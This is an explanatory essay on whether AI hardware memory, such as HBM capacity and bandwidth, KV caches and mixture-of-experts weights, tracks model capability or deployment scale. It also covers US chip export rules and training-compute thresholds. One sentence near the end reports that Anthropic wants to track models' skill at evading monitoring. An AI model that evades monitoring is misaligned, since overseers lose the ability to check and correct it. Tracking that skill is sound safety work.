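# Memory demand in mixture-of-experts and long-context reasoning models, and what it measures beyond training FLOP

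## How language models use arithmetic and memory

Outside observers have mostly estimated the abilities of AI systems from training FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. That count is less informative than it used to be, because some newer models store far more parameters than they compute with, and others gain much of their ability by reasoning at length after training. The amount of memory in AI hardware might be a better capability proxy (a measurable quantity that stands in for ability), or it might mostly track how many users a model serves.

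### One token's path through a transformer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. Almost every large model is a transformer, which turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes that list through dozens of layers. Each layer has matrices of parameters, or weights, which are numbers fixed by training. The chip fetches these matrices from memory and multiplies the token's list by them. After the last layer, the model has a score for every possible next token, and the software draws one from the more likely candidates.

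Each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters, and an attention part, which uses information from the earlier text. The attention part computes a query, a key and a value from the current token, each a shorter list of numbers. It multiplies the query against the key of every earlier token to get relevance scores, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses these to take a weighted average of the earlier tokens' values. Large models run many of these comparisons in parallel, each in its own "head".

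An earlier token's key and value don't change as the text grows, so the system computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

The arithmetic is easy to count. Each weight multiplies one number, and the chip adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations:

forward FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

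Active parameters are the ones the model uses on that token, which in a dense model means all of them. The rule leaves out the comparisons inside attention, which grow with the length of the text. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, calculates that in training these comparisons dominate the arithmetic only when the text has more tokens than about eight times the length of the list of numbers representing each token. For a model that uses 8,000 numbers per token, that is around 64,000 tokens.

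Training costs three times as much per token. After the forward pass comes a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each weight would have changed the error. For every matrix multiplication on the way forward, the backward pass needs two more of the same size: one gives the correction for the weights themselves, and the other carries the error signal back to the layer before. Two operations per weight plus four gives

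pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. The formula covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning, in which the model also writes rollouts (answers to be scored and learned from), needs a separate calculation.

### Prefill, decode and the batch

A model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, fills the KV cache and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares prefill to training because both process many tokens in parallel. The chip can therefore use each reading of the weights for thousands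 of tokens, and its arithmetic speed is often the limit. A decode step for one user reads the same weights to produce a single token.

Those weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. According to SemiAnalysis' *High-bandwidth memory*, HBM's capacity (in bytes) determines which models and batches fit, and its bandwidth (in bytes per second) determines how quickly the processor can stream them.

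Operators make decode cheaper by batching, which means processing one token for each of many users in the same step so that they all share one read of the weights. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, said in a 2026 lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that serving without batching can cost a thousand times more per token.

The KV cache is where this saving stops. Each user's cache holds that user's own text, so a batch of 100 users means 100 caches to store and 100 to read at every step. The size for ordinary attention is

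KV cache per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

with the 2 standing for one key and one value. KV heads can be fewer than query heads, because many models let several queries share a key and value. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, applies the formula to Llama-3-70B, a dense model from Meta with 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. With 16-bit numbers (two bytes each) the cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens. The weights take 140 GB. Some newer designs compress the cache heavily, though in ordinary and compressed versions alike it still grows in step with the text.

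Each request has its own cache, except that the server can keep a single cache for identical opening text that many requests share, such as a company's standard instructions to its chatbot. Singh classes this as a saving in memory capacity, not bandwidth.

### Why decoding leaves the arithmetic units idle

Whether arithmetic or memory limits a task's speed depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads. The threshold is the chip's ridge point, which is its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. Below the ridge point, memory bandwidth limits speed because the arithmetic units have to wait for data, while above it the limit is the chip's peak arithmetic rate.

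Take NVIDIA's B200. NVIDIA (2026) lists a box of eight at 36 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, with 64 TB/s of bandwidth and 1,440 GB of memory. (The datasheet also gives 72 petaFLOP/s, but that figure assumes matrices in which half the entries are zero.) One chip thus has 4.5 petaFLOP/s, 8 TB/s and 180 GB, and

4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 8 × 10¹² bytes/s ≈ 560 operations per byte

Decoding for one user falls far below the arithmetic intensity needed to keep the arithmetic units busy. Each 8-bit weight occupies one byte and is used in two operations, giving an intensity of 2 operations per byte. For a dense model with 70 billion parameters, reading the weights takes 8.75 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.03 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units work for roughly a third of one percent of the time. Switching to 16-bit numbers barely changes this fraction, because it halves both the arithmetic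 rate and the operations per byte. Singh gets nearly the same fraction, 1/295, for the older H100.

If the chip had to store and read only the weights, a batch of about 280 users would bring this model up to the ridge point, but each user's cache also takes up memory and must be read at every step. If the model has the layers and heads of Llama-3-70B, stores its cache in 8 bits, and each user has 10,000 tokens of text, each cache takes 1.6 GB. After 70 GB of weights, one B200 has room for 67 users, with no space left for other working data. Each step reads all 180 GB, which takes 22.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, including attention, takes about 2.5 milliseconds. The chip produces around 3,000 tokens per second, compared with 112 for a single user, but its arithmetic units are idle almost nine-tenths of the time. MatX reports a similar figure as typical, with about 10% efficiency in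 inference and about 70% in training, though it designs chips for this market and has an interest in the gap.

Ma and Patterson find that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening. The gap has grown more slowly in recent years for the 16-bit arithmetic that language models use. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) puts the ridge point at 139 operations per byte for the V100, a chip from 2017, and 281 for the B200. Decoding for a single user performs far fewer operations per byte than either figure.

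Sources differ on how far a large operator can escape the memory limit, partly because they study different attention designs. Singh argues that no realistic batch makes decoding long texts compute-bound, because in ordinary attention the intensity of reading the cache stays the same at any batch size, between 1 and 8 operations per byte for common designs in 16 bits. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* finds that multi-head latent attention (MLA), DeepSeek's method, can raise the intensity to around 200, near the 16-bit ridge point of current chips. MLA does this by storing one compressed record per token that all 128 heads share, provided the calculation is ordered correctly and reuses data already loaded. The two results are compatible because Singh's worked limits are for Llama models without MLA. It is therefore safe to say that memory limits decoding for one user and for most long-context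 serving, though the design of the attention can weaken that limit.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single large block of feed-forward weights in a layer with a router and many blocks of similar or smaller size, called experts. The router is a small matrix that gives each expert a score for the current token. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token. The next layer repeats the selection with its own router and experts.

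*Cacheable by Design* (2026) uses Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, as an example. Its largest version has 128 experts per layer and runs 8 of them (6.25%) on each token. Of its 235 billion parameters, 22 billion (9%) are active for each token. The share of active parameters is larger than the share of active experts because attention and the other shared parts run for every token.

Now put this model beside a dense one with 22 billion parameters. By the formulas above, both need about 44 billion operations per token. Trained on 10 trillion tokens each, both come to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining. Yet at one byte per parameter the dense model takes up 22 GB and the MoE model 235 GB, since

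weight memory = total parameters × bytes per parameter

Inactive experts take up a lot of memory but add nothing to the training FLOP estimate. If stored parameters contribute to a model's ability even when most of them are inactive for any given token, that is a reason to consider memory as well as training FLOP.

The amount of bandwidth that idle experts use depends on the batch size. *Cacheable by Design* points out that they use none when there is a single user, because the chip reads only the experts that the router has picked. In a larger batch, other users' tokens go to other experts, which the chip must also read. If routers chose evenly and independently, 32 users would use about 87% of the experts in a Qwen3 layer, and 64 users would use more than 98%, so each step would read nearly the whole model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, an MoE model from 2023, needs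 as much arithmetic as a dense model with 275 billion parameters but as much memory reading as one with 1.8 trillion.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models also need larger batches to use the hardware fully. Each Qwen3 expert gets on average one sixteenth of the batch, so filling the arithmetic units of a B200 takes about 4,500 simultaneous sequences instead of 280, before counting the caches. In his lecture for Patel, Pope put the required batch at about 300 times the ratio of total to active experts, whatever the model's size. He calculated about 2,400 for a DeepSeek model by assuming that 32 of its 256 experts are active, but the model uses 8, which raises the figure to 9,600. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) concludes that only the very largest cloud companies can run such models efficiently. That may be too strong, since many businesses could reach ten thousand simultaneous sequences,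 but efficient use of MoE hardware does depend on having many users.

### Three quantities of memory

"Memory" in this debate can refer to three amounts, which for the same model may differ by a factor of thousands.

**The memory to run one copy** is the weight memory plus the KV cache of one text. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example needs about 72 GB in 8 bits with 10,000 tokens of text, which fits on one B200. Qwen3 needs two chips for its weights alone, even with a single user. The amount depends only on the model, the number format and the length of the text. A machine with less memory can still run the model if software keeps part of it in slower storage. *Cacheable by Design* tested a desktop computer whose graphics card holds 6% of a 4-bit Qwen3. The rest spills into ordinary memory and then onto a solid-state drive, which limits the model's speed because its bandwidth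 is about 180 times lower than the card's.

**Memory to serve many users.** Here the operator needs

copies × weight memory + users × tokens per user × KV cache per token

With 67 users to a chip, a million simultaneous users of the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 15,000 B200s and 2.7 million GB of memory, over 37,000 times what one copy needs. The added memory increases deployment scale, the amount of work that a fleet of chips does for its users, but doesn't change the model's abilities. More memory per chip can help even when the chips' arithmetic speed hardly changes. SemiAnalysis compared two NVIDIA systems running DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that 50% more memory per chip allowed a better layout and, at moderate speeds, 2.31 times the performance per dollar.

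**Memory in the training cluster.** Training has to hold the weights, their corrections, the optimizer's running averages, and the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass reuses. The intermediate results can take far more memory than the rest. *How To Scale Your Model* works through a model with 64 layers, 8,192 numbers wide, that trains on 4 million tokens at a time. Keeping every intermediate result would take 84 TB, around 600 times the size of the weights. Developers avoid most of this by keeping only some results and recomputing the others, so the memory required depends partly on how much extra arithmetic they accept. The memory installed in a cluster also doesn't show what the training run needed, because developers choose the number of chips chiefly to finish the arithmetic in a reasonable time, and each chip comes with memory. NVIDIA projects training performance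 for a cluster of 32,768 B200s, which would contain 5.9 million GB of HBM, enough for 25,000 copies of Qwen3 in 8 bits.

These amounts can change independently. Halving the KV cache per token greatly reduces the memory needed to serve long texts but barely changes the memory needed to run one copy of the model on a short text. Replacing a dense model with an MoE model of the same active size can multiply the memory needed for one copy by ten without changing pretraining FLOP. If a company's user base doubles, the memory it needs for serving roughly doubles, even if the model stays the same. A national total of HBM purchases combines all these amounts.

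## The case for memory as a measure of capability

Few people argue outright that memory is a capability proxy. The usual claim, which comes mostly from the debate over chip exports to China, is that AI systems now gain much of their ability while answering, and that memory limits how fast they can answer. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, goes furthest. In this guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, he calls inference capacity (how much work a stock of hardware can do running trained models) a primary determinant of the pace of AI innovation, and he calls memory the real constraint on inference. If he is right on both counts, the memory a country owns is some guide to how fast it can advance AI. Getting from there to the ability of the models themselves takes a longer argument, which in its strongest form has five steps:

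1. Sparse models gain ability by storing more parameters, with no more arithmetic per token.
2. Reasoning models gain ability by writing for longer when someone uses them.
3. Training FLOP misses both gains.
4. Memory limits both.
5. A cluster too small to hold a frontier model can't run it at a useful speed, so the memory in a cluster puts a ceiling on the models its owner can use.

Somala argues for steps 2 and 4, and the philosopher Toby Ord argues for steps 2 and 3 in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Neither argues for step 1 or 5, so the complete argument is a reconstruction based on their work and on how the models use memory.

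### Storing more and writing more

Qwen3 needs about ten times the memory of a dense model that does the same arithmetic per token, so Alibaba presumably expected the extra parameters to make the model better. One reason they might is the quantization hypothesis, which says that models acquire knowledge in discrete units and that the number of units a model can learn is proportional to its parameter count. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes this hypothesis. Applying it to experts that are inactive on most tokens is a further assumption, and only experiments on sparse models can show how much those experts add.

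Somala treats the same design as a way to save money, listing DeepSeek's experts among the reasons its R1 reasoning model cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1. The two descriptions are compatible because a developer can use sparsity to get either a better model with the same arithmetic or the same quality with less. In both cases, training FLOP understates the sparse model's capability relative to a dense one.

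The evidence for step 2 is older than today's language models. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained entirely on games against itself. When the trained network chose moves without searching ahead, its Elo rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search, it reached 5,185, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s.

A language model's equivalent of search is to write a longer answer or make more attempts. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish sequential scaling, in which the model writes one longer chain of reasoning, from parallel scaling, in which it writes many answers and the software picks one by majority vote or with a checker. Their theory reproduces the earlier experimental finding that accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount each time the compute used for an answer grows by the same factor. The benefit depends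 on the task, and Ord expects it to be largest where solutions are easy to verify, as in mathematics and programming, and on problems that take people a long time.

### What training FLOP misses

Ord's concern is with regulation that depends on training FLOP. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, had one of 10²⁶. From earlier studies of the trade-off, Ord estimates that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times more pretraining compute. His rule of thumb is

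effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and spends 10,000 times the usual compute on each answer comes out at 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Ord uses this case as his example, and says such a model might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Its actual training FLOP would be a tenth of the EU threshold.

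He doesn't expect the rule to hold without limit. When he wrote, many methods of using extra inference compute stopped improving results beyond a certain point, and a GPT-4-level model might have wasted most of a 100,000-fold increase. But he thought developers were raising that point quickly, since OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

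Ord considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, as one possible fix for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. He is warier of counting inference compute directly, because the threshold would then depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds a similar position emerging across the governance literature, that training-compute thresholds are still useful as a first screen but are not sufficient on their own.

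By itself, Ord's argument supports measuring inference FLOP. Measuring memory might seem to avoid the difficulty he describes, because a regulator can count hardware without watching what each user does, but Ord never proposes this. Memory is the better measure only if it limits inference more than arithmetic does.

### Memory as the common limit

A comparison of two NVIDIA chips gives good evidence for memory as a measure of capability. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay within US export limits on arithmetic speed. The H100's arithmetic rate is over six times the H20's, based on the figure the Council on Foreign Relations gives in *China's AI Chip Deficit* for the H200, which has the same processor as the H100. But the H20 has more memory (96 GB against 80 GB) and more memory bandwidth (4.0 TB/s against 3.4 TB/s). Somala reports that the H20 produces 20% more tokens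 per second at peak and has 25% less delay between tokens in small batches. Its lead in tokens per second is close to its 18% lead in bandwidth, as one would expect if the chip spends nearly all its time reading memory.

The result doesn't hold for every workload. Somala notes that DeepSeek's MLA makes short and medium-length texts more compute-bound, which favours the H100. He says very long texts, which matter most for reasoning models and agents, remain memory-bound even with MLA.

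Sequential and parallel scaling both increase memory use, since a longer chain of reasoning lengthens one cache and each parallel attempt adds another. For the earlier 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits, 64 attempts of 20,000 tokens each need 210 GB for their caches, three times as much as the weights, so memory capacity limits how many attempts can run at once.

Step 5, the minimum-memory argument, is about capacity. It depends on how much a model slows down when part of it is stored outside HBM. Suppose Qwen3 runs in 8 bits on a single B200. The chip has room for 180 of the model's 235 GB, even with no memory set aside for the cache. Each token uses about 14 GB of expert weights, and if the routers choose evenly, about 3.4 GB of that has to come from outside HBM. If that storage is 180 times slower than HBM, as in the desktop test in *Cacheable by Design*, fetching those 3.4 GB takes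 77 milliseconds, while reading everything else from HBM takes about 2.

The model then generates 12 or 13 tokens per second, compared with about 360 on a chip with the same bandwidth and enough memory. An answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes 26 minutes instead of one. A shortage of about a quarter of the memory therefore cuts speed by more than nine-tenths. The delay is worst for reasoning models because they generate the most tokens. Software that keeps the most frequently used experts in HBM would reduce the loss.

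A smaller number format would also reduce the memory a model needs. A model with two trillion parameters takes 2,000 GB in 8 bits, which is too much for a cluster of 16 H100s with 1,280 GB of HBM. In 4 bits it takes 1,000 GB, which fits and leaves some room for caches. A regulator who wanted to set a minimum would therefore have to guess both how large a model is and how far developers can compress it. Too little memory stops an owner from running a frontier model at speed, but an owner with plenty of memory may not have a frontier model to run.

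### Export rules that already use memory

The US government has acted on part of this argument, mainly on step 4. In December 2024 the Commerce Department put HBM itself under export control, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule covers HBM with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre, which included every stack then in production. The Bureau divided bandwidth by area so that chipmakers couldn't avoid the limit by using more, smaller stacks. It reasoned that HBM is critical to training and to inference at scale because faster processors need a similar increase in memory capacity and bandwidth to reach their full capabilities. It also linked HBM to AI applications that could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

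The Bureau's more immediate aim was to slow China's production of its own AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. A count of stacks works well for that purpose. *High-Bandwidth Memory: The Critical Gaps in US Export Controls* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, reports that Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million Samsung stacks before the controls took effect, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each. The count does not show which models will run on those chips.

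It can also miss most of the memory in use. Wang estimates in *Export Controls and HBM* that Chinese-designed chips used about 1% of the world's HBM in 2024, when most of China's leading AI firms were still training on NVIDIA chips. The December rule also excluded HBM already packaged with a processor, because other controls cover finished chips. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this by loosely attaching HBM to very simple processors so that buyers could remove it in China.

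In April 2025, NVIDIA (2025) told investors that it now needed a US licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips), or a combination of the two. The company expected $5.5 billion in charges (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, Reuters). The H20 met the limits on arithmetic but now needed a licence because it moved data quickly. However, the official reason was the risk that buyers would put it in a Chinese supercomputer, and NVIDIA's filing doesn't mention inference.

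The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wanted the restriction, warned in *The H20 Problem* that NVIDIA was about to export over 1.3 million chips optimized for inference, and added that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model. Gupta and colleagues (2024) had found that Tencent named the H20 as the training chip in its documentation for one of its open models. But they called limiting chips by performance threshold "deeply flawed" and a game of whack-a-mole. A memory threshold is open to the same objection, since chip designers can work around it too.

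There is also an economic case against restricting inference chips. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk argues that restrictions would hand most of the future market to Chinese chipmakers, who could spend the revenue on developing training chips. The reader thinks this argument fails once developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, because inference chips then help to build models as well as serve them.

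The government later let H20 sales go ahead. CFR describes the H20 as the best chip on sale to China before President Trump approved the more powerful H200. The terms for the H200 came in January 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that stay below two limits:

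- a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, where TPP is the peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number;
- a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, counting ordinary graphics memory as well as HBM.

The B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s. A chip that needs a licence and has the B200's memory would fail on bandwidth alone, even with modest arithmetic performance.

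The Bureau gave no reason for the bandwidth limit, but the H100 and H200 show why a regulator might want one. IFP notes that both chips have the same logic die, so a limit on arithmetic treats them alike. The H200 is better at inference because it has six stacks of newer HBM, while the H100 has five stacks of an older type.

The argument over whether to sell the H200 was mostly about industrial strategy. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Another motive, according to the AI Frontiers commentary, is that Chinese companies with access to American chips would have less reason to buy Huawei's. CFR opposed the sales, emphasizing that the H200 has nine times the processing power that the export thresholds permit. Kessler has since pressed his staff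 to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

These three measures all use memory bandwidth, and none limits memory capacity. For capacity, the January 2026 rule only has a testing lab confirm what the exporter declares. The three measures are precedents for the view that memory speed matters to AI, but they lend little support to the minimum-memory argument.

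A count of the memory, or any other hardware, inside China would leave out whatever its companies rent abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Most people who bring memory into these debates use it alongside arithmetic, and an example from ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* suggests why. The essay imagines two countries with the same total compute. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, most of them modern, while Huaweiopolis has about 7 million weaker ones, some with low memory bandwidth. The example shows that total arithmetic can miss real differences. But Huaweiopolis, the weaker country, could rank first by total memory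 because it has many older chips such as the H20, which has more memory than an H100.

### Premises that need evidence

The export rules don't settle most of the argument's premises. For the argument to hold, an MoE model's idle parameters must make it noticeably better at equal training FLOP. Long reasoning must continue to need a lot of memory, even though Somala himself reports that MLA shrinks the cache by over 90%. Slower storage must remain too slow for practical use. Frontier training, including the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, must also depend on memory. Otherwise, a developer with little memory could still build a frontier model and rent the hardware to run it.

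The argument also holds only if extra memory goes towards more capable systems and not just more users. Ord points out that the same chips can be used for either, and that if each task takes 100 times more inference, they can handle only 1% as many tasks. Someone who knows only how much memory a company owns can't tell which use it has chosen.

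## The case that memory measures deployment instead

The opposing view is that training determines most of what a model can do, and the memory a company adds afterwards mainly lets it run more copies for more people at higher speed. Total installed memory would then measure the scale of deployment, and training FLOP, despite its faults, would remain the better quick guide to ability.

### What training fixes

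A model's weights are fixed once training ends. Running ten thousand copies takes more memory than running one, but each copy gives the same next-token scores for the same input, apart from small rounding differences. Ability can also rise while memory stays the same. When a developer replaces a model with a better-trained one of the same size, users get the improvement on the existing hardware.

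Reasoning models need more memory to reason for longer, but the amount is small compared with a fleet's total memory. The earlier job with 64 parallel attempts fits on two B200s, including weights and caches, so a company with 100,000 B200s needs only two of them to have this ability. The rest let it serve more users, up to 50,000 running that job at once.

Most of the hardware's computation also happens after training. A training token takes three times as much arithmetic as a served one, so serving uses more arithmetic in total than pretraining once a model has served more than three times as many tokens as it trained on. For the earlier dense model with 70 billion parameters, that threshold is 45 trillion tokens, which a million simultaneous users would reach in about twelve days.

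"Training" here has to include reinforcement learning. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs pace their work with common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives figures from the reply. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149).

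Later training must account for much of these differences, which favours the deployment view. But o1 also writes much longer answers than GPT-4o, so the scores can't separate what o1 learned in reinforcement learning from what it gains by having the time and memory to use that learning.

According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall capability, skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking any of these requires access to the models, so outsiders without it need a cruder measure.

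### Training FLOP as a first filter

The cruder measure in use is a threshold on training FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, describes the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny of the models above it, such as reporting duties, capability evaluations and incident monitoring. That scrutiny, rather than the threshold, shows how dangerous a model is, so the threshold can work as a filter even if it flags some harmless models.

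The article gives six reasons for choosing training compute:

- it rises with performance;
- nobody can train a model without it;
- it is objective and quantifiable;
- developers can estimate it before they start;
- others can verify it afterwards;
- large amounts cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves academics and small companies alone.

HBM shares several of these advantages, since it is expensive and easy to count. But training FLOP is fixed for a particular model, while HBM belongs to a data centre, where the same chips can run one company's model in the morning and another's at night. A regulator could use a model's weight memory instead, but that figure changes with the number format used to store the weights.

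Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run. The EU's AI Act counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, toward its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A model can therefore be under the threshold by the first method and over it by the second. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. There is still no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to the article.

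It also acknowledges that training compute is only loosely linked to ability. Loss falls fairly smoothly as training compute increases, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Better algorithms are a larger problem for any fixed threshold. The article cites research finding that they contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months, so that

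FLOP needed for a given ability after t months = original FLOP ÷ 2^(t/9)

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. If that pace has held for the 30 months since, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP then would need about 10²⁴ now, which is the lower threshold that Ord suggested for other reasons. The article therefore argues that every threshold should come with a mechanism for updating it.

Recent evidence suggests the update is overdue. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less. The Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that he included the models that advanced the frontier. A rule starting at 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed them. In *Welcome to December 6, 2026*, Wissner-Gross (2026) gives this as the reason Anthropic wants rules to start at 10²⁵.

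Better training methods weaken training FLOP as a precise measure of ability more than as a filter, because a regulator can lower the filter's threshold. They do little to strengthen the case for memory, because they also raise the ability of a model of a given size and so loosen the link between memory and ability.

### Epoch AI's bandwidth series

Epoch AI, which produced the best measurement of the world's AI memory, interprets it as a measure of deployment. It estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total has grown by a factor of 4.1 each year. Because memory bandwidth often limits inference, Epoch calls the total a "rough proxy" for the world's capacity to serve AI models.

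Seventy million TB/s is the bandwidth of 8.75 million B200s. At 67 users per chip, as in the earlier example, those chips could serve nearly 590 million users at once, at about 44 tokens per second each. The true capacity is lower, since many chips are older, some are training models or running labs' own experiments, and frontier models are larger than 70 billion parameters. Correcting for these factors would lower the estimate, but the result would still be a number of users or tokens. One copy of a two-trillion-parameter model stored in 8 bits fits on 12 B200s. The total is more than 700,000 times as large, so almost all of it has to be used for copies and caches.

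Epoch AI builds the series by multiplying each quarter's shipments of NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei chips by the bandwidth of each chip. Most of the bandwidths come from manufacturers' datasheets, but Epoch relies on estimates for Huawei's and Amazon's chips. Shipments are also uncertain, so Epoch samples them many times from a distribution fitted to its sales estimates.

The main difficulty is that NVIDIA's accounts combine sales of the H100 and the H200, which have different memory. Epoch models the H200's share of sales as an S-curve, with unknowns for when the share passed half, how fast it rose and where it levelled off. It generates many curves and gives more weight to those that match six pieces of public information. For example, reports from the market research firm TrendForce suggest a share of about 5% in the second quarter of 2024, 25% in the third and 55% in the fourth.

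An error in the split between H100s and H200s would have a limited effect on Epoch's total. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put total sales of Hopper chips outside China at 4 million up to October 2025. Their combined memory bandwidth would be 13.4 million TB/s if all of them were H100s and 19.2 million TB/s if all were H200s. The difference is about 8% of Epoch's total.

Epoch gives a 90% range of 68 to 75 million TB/s, with growth of 4.0 to 4.5 times a year. It gets that range by varying which version of each chip it assumes. The range doesn't account for the difference between chips shipped and chips in use. Some chips wait in warehouses or never go into service, and old ones that wear out are still counted in the total.

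The series probably can't distinguish the two views by itself, because computing power has grown similarly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Both totals rise mostly because companies buy more chips. The B200 came about two years after the H100 and has 2.4 times the bandwidth, an increase of roughly 1.5 times a year. More than half of the 4.1-fold growth in total bandwidth must therefore come from the number of chips. Models also improved over the same years, so a correlation between world bandwidth and the best model's ability would prove very little.

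### The H100 and the H200

Comparing NVIDIA's H100 and H200 comes close to a controlled test of memory. The two chips have the same processor and the same 8-bit arithmetic rate, 1,979 teraFLOP/s. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives the H100 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the H200 141 GB and 4.8 TB/s. Any difference between them in serving a model must therefore come from memory.

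The earlier formulas give the size of the effect for the 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits, with 10,000 tokens of text per user. The figures below leave out other working data and delays between chips.

| | H100 | H200 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second, one user on one chip | 47 | 67 | 1.4 |
| Users that fit on one chip | 6 | 43 | 7 |
| Tokens per second, one full chip | 250 | 1,470 | 5.8 |
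| Users that fit on eight chips | 347 | 645 | 1.9 |
| Tokens per second, eight full chips | 14,600 | 22,000 | 1.5 |

The H200's higher bandwidth alone makes serving a single user 43% faster than on an H100. Its extra capacity matters most when the weights nearly fill the chip, as they do on a single H100, because the H200 then has seven times the room for caches. When the weights are spread over eight chips, they take up a small part of the memory, and the H200s can hold caches for only 1.9 times as many users as the H100s.

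Published comparisons also suggest that the benefit of the H200's extra memory depends on the job. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from an investment firm, puts the H200's output at up to 1.9 times the H100's on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Guidance from Amazon's cloud business, as reported in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), puts the H100 at about 3.5 times the throughput of a small reference chip and the H200 at about 3.8 times, a gain of 9%.

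In each of these cases, the model has the same weights on both chips, so it should give answers of the same quality when given the same prompt and the same number of tokens. This comparison is the best evidence for the deployment view because the memory changes while the processor and the model stay the same.

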